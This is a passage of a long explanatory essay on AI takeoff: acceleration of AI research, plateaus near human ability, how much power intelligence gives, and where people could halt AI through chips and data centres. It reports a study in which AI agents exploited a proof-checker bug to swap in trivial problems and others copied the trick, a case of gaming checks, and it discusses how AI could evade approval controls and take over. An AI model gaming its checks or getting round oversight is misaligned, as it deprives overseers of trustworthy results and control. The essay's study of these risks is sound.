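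Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven records for algorithms, the field most relevant to AI self-improvement. One came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Five contributions were credited to AI, and they made up a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not outstanding by historical standards. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 through better software alone, with no sign of a recent change.

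Secrecy could explain part of the difference between these records and METR's later findings at Anthropic. Companies have good reasons to hide algorithms that make their models cheaper or better, and Anthropic limits how much the public version of its Fable 5 model helps with building frontier AI. People in public competitions may therefore have worse tools than Anthropic's own researchers. But secrecy is a less convincing explanation for chess programs, since AI companies have little to gain by hiding better ones. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws than on improving algorithms, or that some kinds of discovery are harder for AI. The ease of checking security flaws can't be the whole explanation, because a faster algorithm is also easy to test.

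### Does a doubled pace sustain itself?

Ramez Naam argued years ago that gains in AI would run out early. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies and accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

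If his "strength" is roughly the returns ratio, where the threshold is 1, he puts that ratio between 0.1 and 0.2. This is far below most published estimates, and even below the central values that Ho and Whitfill reduced to allow for scarce chips.

Naam's case for diminishing returns depends on the scale he uses to measure progress, as Felten's argument from chess did. He works partly with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration, it used the raw index but took the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. If both then rise in a straight line, the index is growing linearly while the time horizon is growing exponentially. So if every extra point on the index takes ten times as much computing power, returns look terrible when measured in points but may look quite good when measured in task length. To show that the loop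 is weak, Naam needs to know how much each extra point speeds up AI research.

METR's assessment, published five weeks after Naam's essay, provides some evidence on that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from training compute as well as from better software. If each contributed half of past progress and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software contributed two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up itself.

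Better software depends on both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The labour required depends heavily on labour's weight in research output, however. If that weight is one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the same progress would take 8 to 27 times the labour, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

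Cotra also points out that AI's help must keep growing just to sustain the new pace, since ideas get harder to find faster than before and the human workforce grows at about its old rate. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether it will compound. Suppose Anthropic's pace either doubled overnight in October 2025 and then stayed the same, or climbed steadily over the year from its old level to three times that level. In both cases, Anthropic would have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. In the following year, it would make another two years' worth in the first case, and four in the second if the climb continued.

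A self-sustaining loop also has to keep accelerating without a growing supply of chips or people. Anthropic has been adding both, so its results don't come from the loop alone. Tom Davidson divides the loop into three links in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026): more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour. The evidence on the third link changed his mind only slightly.

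Scarce chips would matter at the second link. Davidson argues that strong versions of the bottleneck objection have failed, since labour sped up progress even though compute was growing no faster than before. Cotra's figures help to show which ones. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would be too low, because it caps research output at twice its previous level, which is not enough for software to improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.7, which caps output at five times, would still be possible, so the shortage of chips could stop the acceleration later.

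Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he thinks it "still could go either way" whether progress would then keep accelerating. Even if it didn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is more than people can handle.

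## If progress levels off, would it level off near human ability?

Even if AI progress keeps accelerating for years, it has to level off eventually, but this protects people only if it levels off near human ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six kinds of limit, which lie at very different levels of ability.

The highest limit is that of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could lose a game that starts from a hopeless position. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human level, describes a mathematical version of this ideal, an agent called AIXI that gets the best possible average score across every task a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI. Programs that approximate it improve with more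 computing power, though the crudest ones need vastly more for each small gain. The theory defines the top of the scale but doesn't establish how far below it people are.

The next limit is the most intelligence that the available resources can support. Ord points out that our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expanding beyond it would be slow. The limit of the hardware paradigm is lower, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Neither limit depends on human ability, and present kinds of chip could still become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient.

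The three lower ceilings could be near human level. The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than the best possible program running on the same chips. The training data may lack things that people know but never put into words. Or the first self-improving system may have faults it can't repair, so progress stalls early. Researchers might raise any of these ceilings by changing their methods or collecting different data, so a plateau at one of them could be temporary.

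### Learning from people

The simplest argument for a low plateau is that models learn mostly from what people have written. Genewein and colleagues describe their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", which holds that models can recombine concepts people have already formed but can't discover fundamentally new ones. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

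That is probably right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done it either. People needed centuries of experiments and many generations of scientists. The thought experiment gives a reason to expect slow progress in science from text alone, but it doesn't show that a model would stop at the level of a single person.

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and works best when a program can check them. Ord warns that performance may plateau on tasks where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power. A machine might then be far better than people at proofs but no better at judging whether a policy is wise.

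Grading gets even harder once answers are better than any a person could give. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but could not stop the cheating. If training rewards tricks like this, scores can keep rising without any improvement in ability.

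In some fields, machines may have little room to improve on people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, think people are already close to the limit at many tasks where chance plays a large part. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Chaotic systems impose a similar limit. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely extends the forecast by less than a week, however intelligent the forecaster is. These limits don't show that progress would level off near human ability in fields where more skill still helps.

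### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet argues that intelligence always depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He says children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence. People with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over their circumstances, so he concludes that a better brain alone would achieve little.

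In March 2026 Chollet added a second argument, in posts that Smith also quotes. He called intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less than the last. This fits *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which, in Ord's summary, treats intelligence as the ability to learn many skills efficiently. Chollet accepts that people are not quite at the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages by using tools.

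Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the earlier argument in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asks why the same reasoning wouldn't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, which also depend on their bodies and surroundings. Human intelligence is general enough to have taken people to the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived. He agrees that any mind needs some experience to learn a task, but says this doesn't mean it needs a lot.

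He also thinks differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because everyone has nearly the same brain design. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. Complex abilities therefore have to be built from parts that almost everyone shares. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from his life about what a machine with those advantages could do.

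Yudkowsky's reply shows that we can't infer the limits of intelligence from the best humans, but it doesn't show where those limits are. Chollet could still be right that learning efficiency has a bound not far above the best people. Even then, the gap between machines and people would be large if machines also had much greater speed and memory and people's tools didn't make up the difference. Smith doubts that tools would, because people in a group have to pass ideas to one another in words. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws behind human language with little success, and then language models learned to use it from patterns too complex for anyone to write down. Smith suggests that other parts of science may be like this.

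### The brain as a lower bound

The human brain shows that matter can support human-level intelligence on about 20 watts, and there are good reasons to think much greater intelligence is physically possible. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses 20 to 25% of the body's energy at rest, and about 87% in a newborn. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. *Evolution of the human brain* adds that the brain's layout and the time signals take to cross it limit how much it can process.

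A data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain, and childbirth doesn't limit its size. Engineers can also start again from a new design, which evolution can't do. Yudkowsky notes that no animal has wheels or steel bones, because evolution has no easy series of small steps that leads to them. So the energy needs of a bigger brain and the difficulty of giving birth to it could have stopped its growth long before extra intelligence became impossible. This is strong evidence against a low limit on intelligence itself, but it doesn't show that neural networks trained on human text can go far beyond human ability.

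Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems. Even if no single system could surpass a good human researcher, a company could run many copies, speed them up and let them share everything they learn. Keeping Moore's law going took an 18-fold increase in researchers over several decades, but a company could start 18 times as many copies of a model within hours or weeks. The cost of running them would probably keep falling too. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative estimate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

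A large group doesn't always beat a more capable individual, though. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky blames the group's loss on the slowness of human speech, which AI systems could avoid. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear how much a group of similar models gains from working together.

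### Games, mathematics and code

Machines kept improving past human level in chess and Go. AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played only against itself and reached a level far above any person's in three days. It used a neural network to choose which moves to examine, searched ahead to find better ones, and then trained the network on the results. The improved network made the next search better, so human skill didn't limit how well the program could play.

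Chess programs are still improving almost thirty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human even on old computers, and it gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more, and against Stockfish 18 it wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses.

Go and chess have exact rules and a clear winner, so they can't show what happens where nobody can check the answer. Mathematics is much broader, but its answers can also be checked. Besides the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another AI-assisted, computer-checked proof settles the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Specialists had tried and failed to solve these problems,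 so in parts of mathematics AI's best results already go beyond what people had managed.

AI converted the 500,000 lines of code behind Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. It also found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could give users privileges they shouldn't have, and drafted fixes. These cases are better evidence of superhuman speed than of insights no programmer could have had.

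The recent result hardest to reconcile with a low plateau comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that Chollet himself helped create. It puts a player into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and counts how many actions the player takes to work out the rules and win. Leading models scored below 1% earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November GPT-6.2 had reached 100% and the best models from Google and Anthropic were above 97%.

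ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The test's designers had expected people to keep their lead in learning from few actions. The human participants were ordinary members of the public, so the result doesn't show how AI compares with the best puzzle solvers. AI was also far more expensive, as the run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, while each human participant received about $13 per game attempted.

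### Where AI still trails

AI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on how it managed its memory. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 99.9% with OpenAI's system for carrying its reasoning forward, but 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to keep. Genewein and colleagues say current models are also weak at learning continually from new experience, working with very long contexts and planning reliably. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle whether AI has overcome these weaknesses, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world work. ARC Prize doesn't consider the result proof of human-level general intelligence.

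There may never be a single moment when AI reaches human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether human intelligence is truly general. Progress could level off below human ability in one skill and far above it in another.

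Test scores can also make progress seem to level off. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claimed that self-improvement experiments always level off after one or two rounds. As evidence of diminishing returns, he noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Future models can't improve on GPT-6.2's ARC-AGI-3 score either, however capable they become.

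METR's time horizon has the opposite problem, because it can rise without limit even if ability does not. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. So a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, but another system could still solve much harder problems, or solve the same ones with far less computing power.

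### People with AI tools

The size of the gap also depends on what tools people have. A mathematician with a good AI model can do more than one with pencil and paper, so better AI raises the human baseline too. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore use a fixed standard, under which a superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

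When we judge whether people can keep up, we should count the tools they have now, as long as people add something of their own. At Google DeepMind, for example, people still had to steer or correct most of the AI's code changes, so people and AI together did better than AI alone. A person may also know facts about a customer or a laboratory that the AI lacks, or notice the kind of mistake it tends to make.

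This stops working when people can no longer tell where the AI is wrong. Suppose it answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly. A person who can find and correct all five mistakes raises the score to 100. But if they can't tell which answers are wrong and overrule ten at random, they will on average spoil nine or ten correct ones and lower the score to 86 at best. They would do better to accept every answer, in which case the pair would score the same as the AI, and the measured gap would be zero even though the human contributed nothing.

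Genewein and colleagues consider another definition of superintelligence, in which adding a large group of people makes virtually no difference to what the system can do. They prefer their fixed standard, partly because people would still have to decide which results were worth having. But comparing AI alone with AI plus people would show whether the people still help. The comparison should measure time as well as accuracy, because a person who improves an answer slightly but takes a day to check it may be no help when the AI, or a rival's AI, can act within minutes.

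## How much power does a lead in intelligence give?

Being more intelligent than other people doesn't by itself make someone powerful. A genius in a locked cell has far less power than a mediocre general who can order an attack. Some sceptics who accept that AI may become far more capable than people therefore doubt that the gap would be as dangerous as its size suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that talk of "superintelligence" confuses capability with power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but can do far more because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become another such tool. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the essay, writes that they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more jobs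 to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

Political history also suggests that power rarely goes to the cleverest people. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, points out that leaders of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state. This shows that control is dangerous even without much intelligence, but not that intelligence is little help in gaining control. Political leaders differ far less from one another in intelligence than they would from a much more capable AI.

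### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists often ask how much extra output one more worker or machine would bring. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that we should ask the same about intelligence. A more intelligent AI adds little to a project that is held back by something other than intelligence, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

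Amodei lists five things that could be in short supply or get in the way:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** In a chaotic system, even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
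- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down changes that would work technically.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He rejects the ideas that superhuman intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and that it would add very little. In the short run these limits would hold AI back a great deal, but over time intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors". For example, researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals.

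Amodei's main evidence comes from biology, where he thinks major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that they lacked insight more than data, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. But we only know about missed opportunities like CRISPR because someone eventually noticed them, and this example doesn't show how many other discoveries depend on slow experiments.

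Amodei doesn't think diminishing returns make AI safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks, he says the AI that worries him is the same "powerful AI" he described in 2024, which is subject to all these limits.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can now test the forecasting prediction. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says both predictions are false or soon will be.

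AI has caught up with the best people at forecasting but has not clearly passed them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares the combined predictions of ten professional forecasters with those of ten leading bots, on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 but only −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

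Another test, ForecastBench, has given similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. But the institute last collected predictions from superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how well they would have done on newer questions.

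The company Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, suspects that AI systems get much of their accuracy by copying prediction markets. Its *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. A forum post, *the copier line* (2026), found that no forecaster on ForecastBench clearly beat the market price, though the superforecasters and one AI system came closest.

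So the prediction about forecasting still holds, but only narrowly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he didn't think AI was close to human performance, but now he does. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores show the same change.

How much better AI will get at forecasting depends on how much of the future is predictable. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will eventually get far ahead of the best people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he uses past advances in forecasting and chess to estimate how large that lead could be. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that later happened, he estimates that the best possible AI would have given it between 54% and 62% on average. He admits that these are rough extrapolations, but they suggest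 that the ceiling on forecasting is not very far above the best people.

A lead of a few percentage points can still be valuable. Suppose a trader makes 1,000 bets at even odds, stakes 8% of the available money on each and wins 54% of them. Then $1 would grow to about $25. Real markets would limit this growth, because large bets move the price.

AI forecasts are also much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Even if AI forecasts were only as accurate as those of the best people, a company or government that could get them on demand would gain an advantage, because it could use them for thousands of decisions that nobody would have hired a team for.

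But anyone who wants to change the future needs to predict what would happen *if* they took a particular action, and Alexander reports that AI is weaker at such questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters. This may be the most important advantage humans have left in forecasting, though the institute is still working on a better way to measure it.

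### Persuasion

An AI that can't act directly could still try to persuade people to act for it. Until recently, the evidence that it would be unusually good at this was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, but the results varied widely between studies. For example, AI was more persuasive in conversation than in a single message.

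*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a much harder test. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The experts could choose their issues, do research in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, they raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm.

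When the researchers made the AI respond at human speed and write messages of human length, coached experts could match it. Its advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from producing more information more quickly, not from finding arguments no person could have thought of. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a separate study of 76,977 people and 19 models, in which further training and better prompts increased persuasiveness far more than using a larger model did. Limiting an AI's intelligence might therefore do little to limit its persuasiveness.

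These results count against the view that people are already near the limit of persuasion, but they don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Giving to charity costs money, but it isn't clearly against donors' interests, since many are glad to have given. Persuading an engineer to hand over the password to a power station would be much harder, and at a well-run station, nobody could do much damage with one engineer's password.

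### Luuk's model

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has made the most detailed case that intelligence matters less than control. He gives an agent three scores between 0 and 1, for intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control (C), meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. Its overall power to affect the world, which he calls competence, is:

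IKC + KC + C

Suppose intelligence is 1 and the other two scores are 0.1. Competence is then 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1, or 0.12. Halving intelligence lowers this only to 0.115, while halving control lowers it to 0.06. But control matters most here because Luuk put it in every term of the formula. He calls it an accounting device and doesn't claim it is a calibrated law, so this example illustrates his view and isn't evidence for it.

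Luuk then argues that to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks, a superintelligent AI would need enough knowledge, or a quick way to get it. It would also have to turn that knowledge into control quickly, then use that control to do harm. He thinks this usually fails if the missing knowledge has to come from physical experiments, since even Archimedes could not have discovered relativity with the knowledge of his time. He accepts that a catastrophe could also happen slowly or by accident.

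His computer simulation measures how much time intelligence saves. An agent has to find the productive hypotheses in a large pool, and it can test some of them only after confirming others. With probability b it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that are productive, the chance that its next pick is productive is b + (1 − b)r. Comparing two agents gives the multiplier:

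M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r)

With skill levels of 0.9 and 0.1 and one hypothesis in ten productive, M is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M rises towards 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it. If every hypothesis is productive, choosing well makes no difference and M is 1.

Luuk ran each simulation 100 times. A test takes one unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. In some runs he added authorisation delays at ten important steps, which made those steps take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The average times to finish were:

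| Setting | Skill 0.1 | Skill 0.9 | Perfect skill | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even an agent that always chooses the best available hypothesis needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk concludes that slow experiments set a minimum time for discovery, however intelligent the agent is. He also concludes that authorisation delays slow the most intelligent agents disproportionately, because they waste little time otherwise. In the digital setting, delays make the agent with skill 0.9 take almost five times as long, but the agent with skill 0.1 only 1.6 times as long.

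He recommends concentrating on control, for example by giving AI systems as few permissions as possible and requiring several people to approve important actions. He would also restrict access to dangerous knowledge.

### What the model assumes

The ceiling of 9 comes from the skill levels. If people's skill is 0.009 instead of 0.1, the ceiling is 100, and the simulated speed-up in the physical setting is 55. Nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale, so we can't use the model to work out how large an AI's advantage over them would be.

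A ninefold speed-up is also large. If each physical test took a week, the agent with skill 0.9 would finish in about ten weeks and the agent with skill 0.1 in about 88. That difference could easily decide a race to develop a weapon or a defence against one. Luuk says his model doesn't cover races.

Authorisation delays look less effective in absolute terms. In the digital setting, they slow the more skilled agent by 41 units of time and the less skilled one by 56, so the more skilled agent's head start grows from 80 units to about 95. Such delays give people more time to notice a problem, but they don't help a slower competitor catch up if it faces the same delays. To help people catch up with a dangerous AI, the delays would need to apply to the AI and not to the people trying to stop it.

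The simulation's most important assumption is that tests always take the same time. The perfect agent in the physical setting runs about nine tests. If the first two led to a method that made the rest ten times as fast, it would finish in about 270 units instead of 902. Luuk rightly replies that a new method needs testing too, but he admits that later tests could then become much faster, which the simulation doesn't capture. Amodei expects this kind of discovery to matter most in biology.

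The simulated agent also tests one hypothesis at a time. Luuk argues that running tests side by side can't shorten a single long experiment, and that some experiments depend on the results of others. This is a good point about drugs whose effects take years to appear. But Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of biology's big discoveries don't depend on one another. If nine discoveries were independent, an AI with enough laboratories could make all of them in the time it takes to make one.

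These objections weaken Luuk's numbers more than his general point. An AI still has to wait for some experiments, and running many at once takes money, laboratories and permission. People can refuse to provide these, which gives them a means of control.

### Speed, copies and software

Both the formula and the simulation describe a single agent that makes better choices. AI could also have an advantage in speed and numbers. Amodei imagines that the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work in a day as a million people do in ten days, even if no copy were smarter than a good human expert.

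In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its advantage over coached experts when it had to work at human speed, which is some direct evidence that speed matters. The experiments tested one conversation at a time, but a company can run thousands at once. Luuk accepts that repeated attempts would make weak institutions fail faster, but thinks strong ones could hold out by requiring several people to approve an action through separate channels, so that deceiving one of them isn't enough.

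Luuk's argument is weakest in purely digital settings, as he says himself. An AI can test an attack on a copy of a program thousands of times without waiting for a laboratory, and a successful attack may give it control immediately. For example, each of the nearly one thousand Linux flaws that AI found was, in his terms, knowledge that an attacker could turn into control.

So far, though, the number of flaws that attackers exploit has risen much more slowly than the number of known flaws. AI can also draft fixes, so defenders benefit from its speed too. They may be slower than attackers to use it, because a hospital or a power company has to check that a fix won't break anything, while an attacker usually doesn't care what breaks.

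### Would a small lead be enough?

Many people who expect disaster don't think it would take an enormous gap. El Louadi, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), summarises its thesis as the claim that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity. If that is right, it hardly matters whether AI can reach a thousand times human intelligence or only twice, because the danger begins as soon as AI is superhuman. El Louadi objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present as certain what others consider only probable, and that they rely on thought experiments. His objection that nobody had yet observed self-improvement is now out of date, but his complaint about certainty is fair.

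Chess shows that a modest lead can be enough to win every time. When a program first beat the world champion, an extra pawn would have put the champion back ahead. According to Alexander, the best programs have since extended their advantage to about 2.4 pawns. People have no realistic chance against them from an equal start, even though 2.4 pawns seems small in a game where each side begins with eight pawns and eight stronger pieces. A ceiling on chess skill just above the level of today's programs would not help human players.

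In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. A program left with only its king can't win, no matter how well it plays. People currently control the armies, the factories, the power stations and the computers on which AI runs, so AI would begin with a severe handicap. A small lead in intelligence would be enough to overcome it only if AI could get control of some of these things, or if people handed it over.

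People are already giving AI systems more to do, because an assistant that can send emails, spend money and change software is more useful than one that can only give advice. Luuk warns that commercial pressure encourages companies to grant broad permissions and remove approval steps that slow things down. If companies do this, an AI only slightly better than people could do more damage than a far more intelligent one that had to ask before it acted.

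## What could be shut down to stop a takeoff?

People still own the chips, buildings and power lines that AI depends on, so in principle they could cut it off. They could step in at six points: the supply of advanced chips, the data centres that hold them, a large training run, the use of a new model for AI research inside a company, that model's public release, and a system already running outside its developer's control. Cutting the supply of chips would take effect slowly, and it may not be possible to stop a system that has already spread.

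In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) grade the technology behind 35 measures that governments would need for a halt. All three are researchers at MIRI, which argues for one. Fifteen of the measures face no technical hurdles, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and closing chip factories. Eight don't yet have a working prototype, including chips that report their own location and chips that block forbidden work. So governments could probably shut down AI in general sooner than they could stop only the dangerous part.

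### The supply of chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments could monitor production fairly easily. A handful of governments could stop most of it by closing factories or banning exports. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, with rival states using satellite images and electricity data to check compliance. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began soon enough.

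A moratorium on new chips could stop a takeoff only if progress needed ever more chips. Existing chips would keep running, so the moratorium couldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion unless a shortage of chips strongly held back research. It would also make little difference to a takeoff that lasted only six months, because few new chips would arrive in that time anyway.

Smuggling and China's growing chip industry also weaken restrictions on supply. The US Congress is trying to tighten these restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

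The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers have also considered adding to the defence bill, would require checks on where exported chips are. The chip industry's trade association called the Act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But one of the Act's cosponsors says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The version that a House committee passed in March allows up to a year before the requirement starts. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that it also accepts periodic inspections as one way to comply, and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

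These bills are meant to keep chips out of China and don't limit what American companies do with theirs. Tracking would still be useful for a halt, because chips have to be found before anyone can switch them off.

### The data centres

The quickest way to stop an AI system in a known building is to cut the electricity. The operator, the power company or a government with authority over the site can do this within minutes. A lasting halt is much harder, because the work can move elsewhere unless the halt covers every large data centre in the world.

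Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement for this purpose, to be led by the United States and China. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Members would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

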